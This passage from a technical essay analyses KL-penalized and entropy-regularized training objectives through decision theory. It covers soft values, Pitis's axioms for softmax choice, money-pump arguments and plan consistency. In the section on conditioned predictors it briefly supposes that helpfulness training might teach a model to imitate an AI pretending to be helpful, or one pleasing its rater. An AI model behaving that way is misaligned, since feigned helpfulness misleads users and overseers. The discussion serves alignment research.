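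The distinction matters for agents that use unreliable tools. Hwang and colleagues treat the environment's responses as part of the policy, so the posterior they sample from includes lucky responses. This is reasonable in their method because it runs several simulated attempts and keeps the lucky ones, but an agent that gets only one attempt cannot discard it if it is unlucky.

### The soft value as an attitude to risk

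Under exact conditioning, the gamble is worth log(2.909) = 1.068, slightly more than the certain reward. This is the gamble's certainty equivalent, meaning the guaranteed reward that an expected-utility maximizer with utility exp(reward/β) would consider exactly as good as the gamble. That utility function curves upwards, so large rewards count disproportionately and the agent seeks risk.

The soft value uses the same formula,

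β log Z = β · log( average of exp(r/β) under π0 ),

so it is the certainty equivalent of the base policy's lottery for such an agent. In the two-option example, the base policy gives an even chance of 1 or 0. The risk-seeking agent values this lottery at 0.620, although its average reward is 0.5.

This shows that J contains an expected-utility ranking of base policies. The average of exp(r/β) is linear in the probabilities of π0, so the soft value's ordering of base policies satisfies the independence axiom. It ranks a base policy that always chooses A highest, with a soft value of 1. But if the base policy is a coin toss, J ranks the policy "always A" below that coin toss. The ranking of base policies therefore doesn't remove the conflict with independence, which concerns the lottery the agent chooses.

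Economists know the mirror image of this formula as multiplier preferences, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced to describe decision-makers who distrust their own model of the world. Such a decision-maker imagines that a hostile Nature changes the probabilities, but at a cost proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. The value of a lottery is then

min over p of [ E_p(r) + β · KL(p‖π0) ] = −β · log( average of exp(−r/β) under π0 ).

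In this formula, Nature shifts probability towards B, whereas the agent that maximizes J shifts it towards A, under the same penalty. For an even chance of 1 or 0, Nature lowers the probability of A to 26.9%, and the value is 0.380, which is as far below the average of 0.5 as the soft value is above it. The formula also differs from the adversarial reading of J, in which the imagined opponent changes the rewards but not the probabilities.

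Strzalecki gave axioms for multiplier preferences in 2011. If a decision-maker with these preferences faces only one kind of uncertainty, its choices look like those of an expected-utility maximizer that dislikes risk. To detect its distrust of the model, one must compare its choices over bets with known odds and bets whose odds depend on the model. The theory therefore gives a KL term a clear role in rational choice, but as a measure of doubt about probabilities the agent does not control, whereas the KL term in J applies to probabilities the agent sets.

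### Penalized predictors as conditioned predictors

One can also use the Bayesian reading to deny that the trained model has preferences over outcomes at all. A pretrained language model predicts text, and *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, discusses the hypothesis that training on human feedback leaves it a predictor and changes only what its predictions are conditioned on. Such a model might answer helpfully because it predicts how a helpful text would continue. The independence axiom would then not apply, because it constrains preferences, not predictions. This avoids the conflict but gives up the claim that the model's objective concerns what happens in the world.

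Some rewards correspond to clear conditions. If the reward is 1 when a simulated camera image contains a cat and 0 otherwise, maximizing it amounts to conditioning on a cat in the image. With the KL penalty, this holds exactly only as the penalty weight β approaches zero. At β = 1, the odds of a cat rise by a factor of 2.72, which is only a partial update. Hubinger and colleagues describe β as setting the strength of the update.

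Other rewards do not correspond to a single clear condition. A model rewarded for beautiful images might learn to predict a more beautiful world, or a person trying to please the rater. Training for helpfulness could likewise teach a model to predict a helpful AI, or an AI pretending to be helpful. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, so that developers at least know which likelihood they are supplying.

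Whether trained models behave like conditioned predictors is an empirical question. Hubinger and colleagues see mode collapse as evidence against this, because a trained model settles on one successful kind of reply and neglects others that may be equally good. A posterior would keep equally rewarded replies in the same proportions as the base policy, so this kind of collapse departs from π*.

Collapse onto a reply with a higher reward is weaker evidence. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that π* itself puts nearly all its probability on one strategy when the gap in reward is large relative to β. If a strategy has a base probability of 10% and earns a reward 1 higher than any other, then at β = 0.1 its target probability is at least 99.96%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because it keeps every allowed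 action's probability above zero, but in this example all the other strategies together have a probability of at most 0.04%. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to check whether training preserves the original proportions of replies with equal rewards.

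## Applying the axioms to chance but not to the agent's own choices

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a 73.1% chance of A is the same lottery whether a roulette wheel or the agent produces it. A defender of J can object that the independence axiom makes sense for the wheel but not for the agent's own choices.

Pitis developed this defence for the entropy bonus in 2026. It applies the classical axioms to randomness from the environment and separate axioms to the agent's own choices. Whether it also defends a KL penalty depends on how removing an option from a set changes the set's value.

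### Chance nodes and choice nodes

A decision problem that unfolds over time has chance nodes, where the environment determines what happens next, and choice nodes, where the agent selects an action. Pitis considers independence natural at a chance node, because the agent has to accept whatever happens. At a choice node the agent can adapt, so having the options may be worth more to it than any fixed lottery over their results. Economists have studied this preference for flexibility since the 1970s. Someone booking a restaurant for next week may prefer one that serves both fish and meat, because they don't yet know which they will want.

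To separate the environment's randomness from the agent's, Pitis defines a base prospect as a starting state together with a deterministic policy. The policy may depend on past events, but it never randomizes, so all the randomness comes from the environment. In a lottery over base prospects, a random draw selects one prospect before the agent starts, and the agent then follows that prospect's policy. Pitis applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms only to these lotteries.

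Pitis had earlier applied the axioms more broadly. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) counted randomized policies as lotteries, so independence covered them too. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) extended its results to agents that randomize, but only for practical reasons, and remarked that a clear justification for such policies would be of great value. The 2026 paper tries to provide that justification.

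The narrower scope changes the result of the coin test, in which the agent names A or B, gets the option it named on heads, and gets A on tails. When J scored the whole outcome lottery, the agent preferred A to B but named B. Under Pitis's proposal, "name A" and "name B" are deterministic plans, and the coin flip is part of the environment. Naming A is worth 1 and naming B is worth 0.5, the average of 1 and 0, so the agent names A, as independence requires.

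Restricting the axioms to chance works only if the bonus or penalty covers just the agent's own choices. A penalty on the distribution of final outcomes also counts randomness from chance events, such as a coin flip, so the axioms are violated again. A penalty on actions meets the condition because penalized control averages a gamble's reward before applying the exponential.

### Axioms for choosing

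Let q(a) be the value of taking action a, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Let V be the value of facing a whole menu of actions. Pitis places four conditions on the choice probabilities and on V:

- Policy IIA. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values.
- Value IIA. The probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
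- Policy monotonicity. A better action has a higher probability.
- Value monotonicity. Making an action better never makes the menu worse.

Policy IIA (independence of irrelevant alternatives) rules out some reasonable ways of choosing. Suppose an agent is unsure what its options are worth, so it draws a guess for each from its beliefs and picks the option with the highest guess. Its guess is 2 or 5 for option a and 0 or 4 for option b, with all four combinations equally likely. It then picks a three times as often as b. If we add an option c that is certainly worth 3, it picks a only twice as often as b. Adding c changes the ratio between a and b, which violates Policy IIA.

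Pitis's paper introduces Value IIA and calls it a strong assumption. The argument for it starts from Policy IIA, under which removing an action with probability p multiplies the probability of every other action by 1/(1 − p), whatever else is on the menu. Removing either of two equally probable actions therefore has the same effect on the agent's choices, and Value IIA requires it to have the same effect on the menu's value.

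Value monotonicity also implies that adding options never makes the agent worse off. Pitis treats removing an action as lowering its value without limit, so adding an action amounts to raising its value from an arbitrarily low level.

### From the axioms to the soft Bellman equation

The theorem assumes at least three actions and a discount on the future. It also assumes dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent's preferences today between plans for tomorrow match its preferences tomorrow. Under these assumptions, the four conditions hold exactly when there is a positive number β such that

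π(a) = exp( q(a)/β ) / Σ exp( q(b)/β ),

V = β · log Σ exp( q(b)/β ) = E[q] + β · H(π),

where the sums run over all actions b on the menu and H(π) is the policy's entropy. The first line is the softmax policy, the standard model of random choice in reinforcement learning. The second shows that the menu is worth the average value of the agent's choices plus an entropy bonus.

The softmax policy follows from Policy IIA. Let ψ(d) be the ratio between the probabilities of two actions whose values differ by d. With three actions, the ratio of a to c equals the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c, so

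ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂).

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(d/β) for some positive β. With only two actions, ψ doesn't have to satisfy such an equation, and many other functions would work.

To derive the entropy bonus, Pitis uses Value IIA. Let f(p) be the value that a menu loses when it loses an action of probability p. Starting from a menu of two actions, we can remove either one, which gives

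V = q(a) + f(π(b)) = q(b) + f(π(a)).

The difference f(π(a)) − f(π(b)) therefore equals q(a) − q(b), which under the softmax policy is β · log(π(a)/π(b)). A menu of three actions gives another equation, because its value has to be the same whichever order we add the actions in. One solution to both equations is

f(p) = −β · log(1 − p).

To show that there is no other solution, let h(p) be the difference between f(p) and this one. The equations imply that h is continuous, is zero at p = 0, and takes the same value at p and 1 − p. Suppose h had a positive maximum at some p₀. The three-action equation then implies that h has the same maximum at p₀(1 − p₀). Repeating this step gives probabilities that shrink to zero, all with the same positive value of h, which contradicts h being continuous and zero at p = 0. The same argument rules out a negative minimum, so h is zero everywhere. Adding actions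 to a menu one at a time and summing the gains then gives the formula for V.

In the two-option example with β = 1, the menu of A and B has value log(e + 1) = 1.313. The agent picks B 26.9% of the time, so removing B should lower the value by −log(1 − 0.269) = 0.313, to 1. This matches the value of the menu with only A.

The last step extends the result to decisions over time. A Bellman equation gives the value of an action in terms of the values of the situations it leads to. Putting V into it gives the soft Bellman equation,

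Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ β · log Σ exp( Q(s′, a′)/β ) ],

where R is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state and a′ an action available there. The expectation averages over chance, and the logarithm scores the agent's next choice. Pitis has to assume that the agent averages over chance in this way when further choices lie ahead, because the axioms for base prospects settle the matter only for plans that never randomize.

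The axioms exclude the two usual alternatives. An agent that values a menu at the average reward of its choices violates Value IIA, because when all options are equally good, removing one doesn't change the menu's value, whether that option's probability was one half or one tenth. An agent that always takes the best option violates Policy monotonicity, because it gives the second-best and the worst option the same probability, zero. Pitis concludes that choosing between the ordinary and the soft Bellman equation is a design decision about whether the agent should value its own ability to choose.

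### The entropy bonus as the value of having a choice

Getting A 73.1% of the time and B otherwise is worth 0.731 if a roulette wheel decides, but 1.313 if the agent chooses with the same probabilities. The outcome lottery is the same, so the extra 0.582 must come from the agent making the choice. Pitis calls it an option premium, reasoning that an agent that does its own randomizing could still do something else.

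The formula rewards spreading probability over the options rather than having them, so the premium does not quite measure that ability. An agent that could choose B but always chooses A is just as free to do something else, but its policy scores 1 because it has no entropy, the same score it would get if B had never been available.

Flexibility normally has value because the agent may learn something before it chooses. In the two-option example, the agent has nothing to learn, since A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) describes a case in which the premium would be real. A random shock changes the worth of each option, and the agent sees the shocks just before choosing. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and the right spread, the option that is better after the shocks is worth 1.313 on average. If the outcomes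 include the shocks, the entropy bonus is then part of an ordinary expected utility over outcomes.

Pitis mentions a related argument that repeatedly maximizing over noisy estimates produces errors of approximately this kind, but adds that an exact version would need a justification for the noise. Moreover, if the noise affects only the estimates, the agent would expect 1.313 on average from its preferred option but receive only 0.731, so the premium would be a mistake rather than a benefit.

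The theorem does not explain why choice should be valuable. Pitis acknowledges that the paper assumes this, and that the theorem replaces the question "why softmax and the entropy bonus?" with "why Policy and Value IIA?" The axioms do not determine β either. Multiplying all rewards and β by the same number leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, so only their ratio matters, and no axiom fixes how much reward a choice is worth.

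Valuing choice can reduce the reward an agent earns. Pitis proves that average reward never increases as β rises. At β = 1, the agent in the two-option example loses an average of 0.269 in reward by sometimes choosing B. In unusual environments, the value of choosing can become infinite. Pitis describes an agent with a safe action, which gives a reward of 10 and halves the weight of everything that follows, and a risky action, which gives a reward of −25 and doubles that weight. Always taking the safe action is best and is worth 20. But the softmax policy always gives the risky action some probability, and when β exceeds about 2.6, the soft Bellman equation has no finite solution. An additional axiom excludes such cases by requiring that the far future eventually stop mattering under any policy.

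### Ten paraphrases and one distinct answer

Policy IIA is least convincing when some options are nearly the same. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax policy gives each reply the same probability, so the paraphrases get about 91% in total and the other reply about 9%.

Paraphrases also distort the value of the menu. At β = 1, a menu with one paraphrase and the distinct reply is worth log 2, or 0.693, more than either reply alone. Adding the other nine paraphrases increases this premium to log 11, or 2.398. If the premium measures the value of flexibility, those nine should add almost nothing, because they only reword a reply already on the menu.

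Pitis suggests the nested logit model from economics, in which the agent first chooses a group of similar replies and then a reply within it. In this example, the odds in favour of the paraphrases become 10^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how far the paraphrases count as separate options. Their combined probability is 91% at λ = 1, 76% at λ = 0.5, and close to 50% as λ approaches zero. But someone has to decide which replies belong together, and Policy IIA no longer holds between groups.

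A KL penalty makes the result depend on the base policy instead. With equal rewards, the best policy is the base policy. If the base model gives all eleven replies equal probability, the split is again 91% to 9%. If it gives the distinct reply 50% and each paraphrase 5%, the split is even. Dividing an option into copies doesn't change its total probability as long as the copies' base probabilities add up to that of the original. The KL penalty handles duplicates better than the entropy bonus only if the base model has divided its probability sensibly.

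### Whether the result carries over to a KL penalty

Pitis notes that training on human feedback usually involves a KL penalty and gives a matching version of Policy IIA:

log( π(a)/π(b) ) = ( q(a) − q(b) )/β + log( π0(a)/π0(b) ).

The best policy under J satisfies this condition, but the theorem also requires a matching version of Value IIA, which the paper does not give.

The value of a menu under a KL penalty depends on what happens to the base policy when the menu changes. Suppose that only A is available. One possibility is to renormalize the base policy, so that it now picks A every time. Choosing A then incurs no penalty, and the menu is worth 1. Another is to keep the original base probability of one half, so that choosing A still incurs a penalty of 0.693. With β = 1 and an even base policy over A and B, the menus have these values:

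| | Entropy bonus | KL penalty, base renormalized | KL penalty, base weights fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu with only A | 1 | 1 | 0.307 |
| Menu with only B | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Menu with A and B | 1.313 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Change from adding B to A | +0.313 | −0.380 | +0.313 |

From the full menu, all three agents choose A 73.1% of the time. But adding B to a menu with only A makes the entropy-bonus agent better off and the agent with a renormalized base worse off. When only A is available, the renormalized base policy always chooses A, so the agent matches it and incurs no penalty. Once B is added, the base policy chooses B half the time, and the agent must either follow it and lose reward or depart from it and incur a penalty.

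In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) proposed valuing a set of actions with an operator they called mellowmax. It takes the logarithm of the average of the exponentials, whereas the entropy bonus leads to the logarithm of their sum. Asadi and Littman noted that mellowmax can also be derived from a KL penalty, and it is the soft value for a uniform base policy. Pitis observes that mellowmax violates Value IIA. This is easiest to see when all the actions are equally good. Mellowmax then gives the set the value of a single action, however many it contains, so removing one doesn't change that value, whatever the action's probability was.

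For any base policy that we renormalize for each menu, the loss from removing action a is

−β · log(1 − π(a)) + β · log(1 − π0(a)).

Value IIA fails because the loss depends on the action's base probability as well as on how often the agent chooses it. The loss is positive only if the agent chooses the action more often than the base policy does. In the two-option example, the agent chooses B 26.9% of the time and the base policy chooses it 50% of the time, so B makes the menu worse.

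Fudenberg and Strzalecki studied a family of agents that subtract κ · log n from the value of a menu with n options, where κ measures aversion to choice. Setting κ = 0 gives the entropy bonus, and κ = 1 gives a KL penalty towards the uniform policy on each menu. Every value of κ gives the same choice frequencies within a final menu. In the two-option example, the agent picks A 73.1% of the time whatever κ is, but it prefers having B on the menu only if κ is below 0.452.

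To find out whether an agent likes choosing, we therefore have to observe how it chooses between menus. An agent with κ = 0 never minds an extra option, while an agent with κ = 1 may prefer to have one removed. If the result will arrive on the same date whenever the agent decides, the agent with κ = 0 prefers to decide early, because it likes choosing and discounts the future. The agent with κ = 1 dislikes choosing, so it prefers to decide later.

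### What changes if the base weights stay fixed

Keeping the original base weights restores Value IIA. Removing B then lowers the value by 0.313, the same amount as under the entropy bonus, and in general the loss is again −β · log(1 − π(a)). The agent with a KL penalty behaves exactly like an agent with an entropy bonus whose options are worth r(x) + β · log π0(x), and Pitis's theorem applies to it.

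But these values depend on the base policy. In Pitis's framework, a menu with one option must be worth the same as that option, so A must be worth 0.307 even though its reward is 1. If the base policy is uneven, an option with a lower reward can be worth more than one with a higher reward.

In the example with three buttons, buttons 1 and 2 both produce A with certainty, but their base probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4. With fixed base weights, pressing button 1 is worth −1.303 and pressing button 2 is worth 0.084. The agent's preferences over lotteries of such plans obey independence, but they are not preferences over outcomes, because the agent values two plans with the same result differently.

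Which version applies in practice depends on how developers compute the penalty when they restrict a model's replies. The weights stay fixed if developers block some replies but still compare the model with the original base model. The weights are renormalized if developers also block those replies in the base model and rescale its remaining probabilities. If the set of available replies never changes, training provides no basis for choosing between the two versions.

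### Outcome preferences together with an attitude to choosing

If the reward depends only on the outcome, an agent with an entropy bonus can have ordinary preferences over outcomes whenever chance decides between them. It ranks those lotteries by expected reward, and the bonus affects only its attitude to making its own choices. A KL penalty with a renormalized base policy can be treated the same way, although Pitis's theorem does not cover that case.

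Pitis assumes the opposite, that an agent should like a lottery at least as much when it does the randomizing itself. Under a KL penalty, the 73.1% chance of A is worth 0.731 when a roulette wheel does the randomizing and only 0.620 when the agent does. The penalty never makes the agent's own randomizing worth more than the wheel's, so the value of having a choice cannot justify the penalty. Its defenders need another reason, such as the effort that control takes or caution about the reward.

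Separating chance from choice also does not turn J as a whole into a preference over outcomes, because J still distinguishes between the wheel and the agent when both produce the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The separation is most informative for an agent in an unpredictable environment, such as a coding agent with unreliable tools, because its reward term then ranks many real lotteries. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, if the outcome is the text itself, almost all the randomness after the prompt comes from the model. Independence would then constrain only how the model ranks lotteries that never occur in its training.

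## Checking for money pumps and changes of plan

An agent whose penalty covers the whole lottery over outcomes violates the independence axiom, but the violation may not harm it. Coherence arguments are meant to show that the violation does harm the agent by its own standards. If they are right, J is a defective way to rank outcomes, but if the agent loses nothing it cares about, the violation means only that J ranks something other than outcomes.

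### What coherence arguments claim and what the theorems prove

Yudkowsky (2017) gave a well-known version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They are about to get a mushroom slice, but they pay a penny to switch to pineapple, then swap for free to onion and again to mushroom. They end up with the original slice and one penny less. This strategy is dominated, meaning that another strategy, in this case refusing all trades, does strictly better. Yudkowsky presents such examples as a glimpse of a large family of theorems that all point to expected utility. He suggests that if we cannot see a powerful AI making such mistakes, it will look to us as if it had consistent utilities.

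The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem derives expected utility from the avoidance of dominated strategies. Neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, refers to exploitation. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book arguments constrain only degrees of belief.

The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument, comes closest. According to the theorem, a policy for choosing actions based on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. However, the theorem assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences over actions in each set of circumstances. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that the essay's examples are only "intuitive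 arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

Without a theorem, the case rests on money-pump arguments, which need assumptions about how the agent chooses. Thornley's main target was the argument for completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. The agent has a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the egg with the extra dollar. A trader might get it to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. But the agent can avoid this with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Because of the gap, this policy never makes it act against a preference.

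An agent that maximizes J has no such gaps. It is indifferent between A for certain and a 35.2% chance of A, but any extra reward on either side breaks the tie. It also can't trade in a circle like the pizza eater, because every trade it accepts must raise its score, so no series of trades can leave it with a lower score than it started with. The argument for independence is the one that matters for this agent.

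### The money pump for independence

Yudkowsky uses a version of the Allais paradox to show how violating independence can make someone lose money. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that leaves the player with nothing half the time. Suppose a switch determines which gamble someone with these preferences will play if they win the toss, and it starts at the $1 million. Before the toss, they pay a penny to switch to the $5 million gamble. If they win the toss, they pay another penny to switch back.

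The same trick works on the agent in the two-option example if the penalty covers final outcomes, including those that a coin decides. As before, the base policy is even and β = 1. This time the coin test for independence includes a switch, which starts at A. The agent gets A on tails and whatever the switch shows on heads. If a fee lowers the reward without affecting the penalty, the agent pays a small fee to move the switch to B, because that raises its score from 0.307 to 0.5. If the coin then lands heads, the agent compares A for certain with B for certain and pays again to move the switch back. It ends up paying one fee on tails or two on heads to get A, which it would have got without paying if it had left the switch alone.

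An agent that looks ahead would not fall for this. It would see that it was going to move the switch back, so the first fee would buy nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore uses a different sequence, in which foresight is what gets the agent into trouble. Applied to the two-option example, it works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a ticket that gives it B on heads and A on tails.
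2. Before the toss, a trader offers to exchange it, for a fee of 0.1, for a sealed ticket with the same two results. Nobody can change a sealed ticket later.
3. If the agent keeps the original ticket and the coin lands heads, the trader will offer to replace B with A for free.

The agent knows that after heads it would accept the free replacement, because A for certain scores higher than B for certain. Keeping the original ticket therefore means getting A whatever happens, which scores 0.307. The sealed ticket scores 0.5 minus the 0.1 fee, or 0.4, so the agent buys it, and it would pay any fee up to 0.193. But it could have had the same results for free by keeping the original ticket and refusing the replacement.

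So far the agent has not been able to randomize, and an agent that likes mixtures might do better if it could. Suppose it can choose A with any probability after heads. The best plan before the toss is to choose A 46.2% of the time on heads, which makes the overall chance of A 73.1% and scores 0.620. After heads, however, the agent considers only the choice in front of it and picks A 73.1% of the time. That raises the overall chance of A to 86.6% and lowers the score, as judged before the toss, to 0.567. Before the toss, the agent would therefore pay up to 0.053 for a machine that made the choice on heads with the planned probability, so randomizing makes the pump less profitable but does not stop it.

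Independence would have prevented this. *Money pumping*, a short analysis of the axioms, proves that if an agent satisfies independence and strictly prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery must turn out better after at least one result of the draw. It concludes that no series of draws and trades can bring such an agent back to where it started through deals it likes. When the agent in the two-option example trades a guaranteed A for the even lottery, it gets B instead of A on heads and still gets A on tails, so neither result is an improvement.

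Gustafsson distinguishes several versions of independence, and the stronger ones take more assumptions to defend. This agent violates even the weakest, as the coin test showed, so the money-pump argument against it needs few premises. The agent must be able to predict its own later choices and be willing to pay at least a little for what it prefers. It is willing to pay because J rises and falls smoothly with the reward. Critics dispute the premise Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which is that what it is rational to choose at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.

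### Whether past risks still count

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that independence follows from two conditions on choices over time. One is dynamic consistency, which means that the agent carries out the plans it makes. The other, which decision theorists call consequentialism, is that the agent ignores branches of the decision tree that are no longer possible. An agent that violates independence therefore violates at least one of these conditions. The agent in the ticket example ignored the branch that the toss had ruled out, so its choice after the toss did not match its plan.

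The agent could give up the other condition instead. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) argued that a risk an agent has run is part of what it has experienced, even if the possible good or bad result never happened. An agent whose preferences do not treat branches separately has no reason to disregard such a risk once it is over. For example, a parent might toss a coin to decide which of two children gets the only sweet. If the coin favours the first child, the parent does not toss again, even though the parent had preferred tossing a coin to simply giving that child the sweet, because the other child has already had a fair chance.

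If past risks count, the agent in the ticket example keeps B after heads, because A was already a possibility on tails. When it can randomize, it chooses A 46.2% of the time, as planned. It has no use for a sealed ticket or a machine, so it won't pay for one.

The price is that its behaviour now depends on things that can no longer happen. The best probability of choosing A is different in each of these cases, though the agent faces the same two buttons:

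| What came before | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|
| No coin toss | 73.1% |
| A toss that would have given A on the other side | 46.2% |
| A toss that would have given B on the other side | 100% |

To choose correctly, the agent has to remember every relevant toss, and someone has to decide how far back relevance goes.

Gustafsson considers and rejects several ways an agent might stick to a plan. If the agent would now prefer to depart from the plan, following it means acting against its own preference. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it concedes that the original ones were faulty. If it cares about the plan for its own sake, it needs a reason, and having made the plan is not one. Machina's reply is closest to the last of these, except that the agent cares about the risk rather than the plan. The parent can give a reason for caring about the risk, which is fairness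 to the second child. It is hard to find a similar reason for the agent with the two buttons, since the lost branch is relevant only because the penalty was calculated over the whole lottery.

For a trained policy, that may be enough to stop the pump, even if it isn't a good reason. Training scores the policy over complete episodes and adjusts its probabilities for every situation in advance. If the episodes included the coin toss and the penalty covered the final outcomes, training would push the probability of A after heads towards 46.2%. A network that simply applied these probabilities would not recalculate them after heads, so it would keep to the original plan. A system that replanned at each step, applying the same penalty to the outcomes still possible, would be vulnerable to the pump.

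The usual penalties avoid this issue because they cover only the agent's own choices, not the environment's coin flip. If the coin lands tails, the agent makes no choice and receives no penalty. The agent plans to choose A 73.1% of the time if the coin lands heads, and it still wants to do so after seeing heads. Hammond's two conditions can both hold because the agent satisfies independence for randomness that comes from the environment.

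### Why plans under a KL penalty do not unravel

That leaves plans in which the agent makes several choices of its own. A preference for mixtures could still cause trouble here if the best plan at the beginning stopped being best halfway through. Take an agent that makes two choices between left and right, with a uniform base policy and β = 1. The reward depends on the whole path. Planning over complete paths gives each one a probability proportional to exp(reward):

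| Path | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 2 | 53.4% |
| Left, right | 0 | 7.2% |
| Right, left | 1 | 19.7% |
| Right, right | 1 | 19.7% |

The agent therefore starts by going left with probability 0.607.

Now let it plan one step at a time, starting from the end. After going left, it chooses between rewards of 2 and 0, and the best policy takes the 2 with probability 0.881. The soft value of this choice is log((e² + 1)/2) = 1.434. After going right, both paths pay 1, so the agent can follow the base policy without a penalty and the soft value is 1. The first choice is then between 1.434 and 1, and the best probability of going left is

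exp(1.434) / ( exp(1.434) + exp(1) ) = 0.607,

the same as before. The second choices match too, since 53.4% is about 88.1% of the total probability of going left.

The agreement comes from the chain rule, which splits the divergence over whole paths into a separate term for each of the two choices. Once the agent has gone left, the first term is fixed. The agent then maximizes expected reward minus β times the divergence of the remaining choice, which has the same form as the original objective. No term connects the second choice to the path the agent didn't take. If the agent reconsiders at this point, it therefore makes the choice it had planned, so it would pay nothing for a device that held it to the plan.

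The agent must include future penalties when it plans. After going left, it will earn an average reward of 1.762. If it compared that with the reward of 1 on the right and left out the penalty still to come, it would go left 68.2% of the time, which is too often by its own objective. That would be a planning mistake rather than a conflict between the plan and the later choice.

The penalty weight also has to stay the same. If the agent made its plan at β = 1 and then reconsidered at β = 0.5 after going left, it would take the reward of 2 with probability 0.982 instead of the planned 0.881. Discounting can also change the plan. Suppose the agent multiplies rewards one step away by 0.9 but subtracts the path's divergence in full. At the start, it plans to take the reward of 2 with probability 0.858. After going left, the reward is immediate, so it prefers a probability of 0.881. Discounting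 the penalty at the same rate as the reward removes this difference.

Results from finance support this. The entropic risk measure assesses uncertain payoffs with the formula behind multiplier preferences, in which an imagined opponent changes the probabilities subject to a KL penalty. According to *Dynamic risk measures* (2010), it is consistent over time if its risk-aversion parameter, which corresponds to 1/β, is constant. If the parameter only rises or only falls, the measure still satisfies a weaker, one-sided form of consistency. The paper also notes that the entropic measure is the only consistent one within a broad class of measures that depend only on the distribution of payoffs. Agents of this general type can have other penalties, and Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, give a condition under which these are consistent too. But few penalties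 that depend only on a comparison of two distributions meet it. Lacker (2015), in *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences*, links consistency over time to the chain rule and shows that the KL divergence is essentially the only divergence that satisfies it.

The chi-squared divergence shows what goes wrong without the chain rule. It is defined as

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π(x)² / π0(x) − 1,

and like the KL divergence it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If we charge it on whole paths with a weight of 1, the best plan for the rewards above gives the four paths probabilities of 37.5%, 12.5%, 25% and 25%. The agent goes left half the time. If we charge it separately on each choice and add up the results, the agent goes left 53.1% of the time. A penalty on paths and a penalty on steps are now different objectives, whereas with the KL divergence they were the same.

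The agent can also change its plan partway through. If both rewards on the right are lowered from 1 to 0 and the chi-squared penalty still applies to whole paths, the best plan is to go left 62.5% of the time and then choose the reward of 2 over the reward of 0 with probability 0.70. But once the agent has gone left and applies the same kind of penalty to the remaining choice, it prefers a probability of 0.75. The two probabilities differ because squaring a path's probability multiplies the two steps together instead of adding them. Going left more often than the base policy does therefore increases the penalty for any further departure on that side by a factor of 1.25. The penalty on the remaining choice alone doesn't include this factor.

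An agent that foresaw the change would give up as much as 0.007 to have its second choice fixed at 0.70, although it could choose with that probability without giving up anything. This is a small money pump, and it works without the coin toss that the earlier one needed. Under the KL penalty, the agent takes the 2 with probability 0.881 whatever the value of the right-hand side. A chi-squared penalty applied step by step would also be safe, because the penalty for each step would again be separate. The KL divergence is unusual because developers can use it to penalize whole replies and still get an agent that sticks to its plans.

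### Paying to have an option removed

The KL agent can still pay for something it could have had for free. In the two-option example, suppose someone offers to remove B for a fee of 0.3, and assume that the base policy is rescaled to the remaining options, so that taking the only option carries no penalty. If the agent accepts, it gets A and keeps a reward of 0.7. If it refuses, it chooses between A and B itself, which is worth 0.620. It therefore prefers to pay, although it could refuse the offer and choose A.

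Fudenberg and Strzalecki built their theory to cover decisions of this type, in which an action today limits later options without changing anything else. They also show how to detect the preference from choices alone, starting with a single menu of all the alternatives: A for free, B for free, and A with the fee. An agent of this kind picks free A 47.4% of the time, A with the fee 35.1%, and B 17.4%. It ranks smaller menus by the average of these probabilities across their options. The average for free A and free B is 32.4%, which is less than 35.1%, so the agent prefers a menu with only the fee version of A to a menu with free A and free B, even though it picks free A more often than the fee version when both are available.

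Whether this is a loss depends on whether we count the penalty. By reward alone it is a loss, because the agent gets 0.7 when it could have had 1. But choosing A for certain from the full menu incurs a penalty of 0.693, which leaves 0.307 if the penalty counts too, so the agent does better by giving up 0.3 to avoid it. Similarly, paying a hotel to empty the minibar is worthwhile only for a guest who finds it unpleasant to resist the chocolate.

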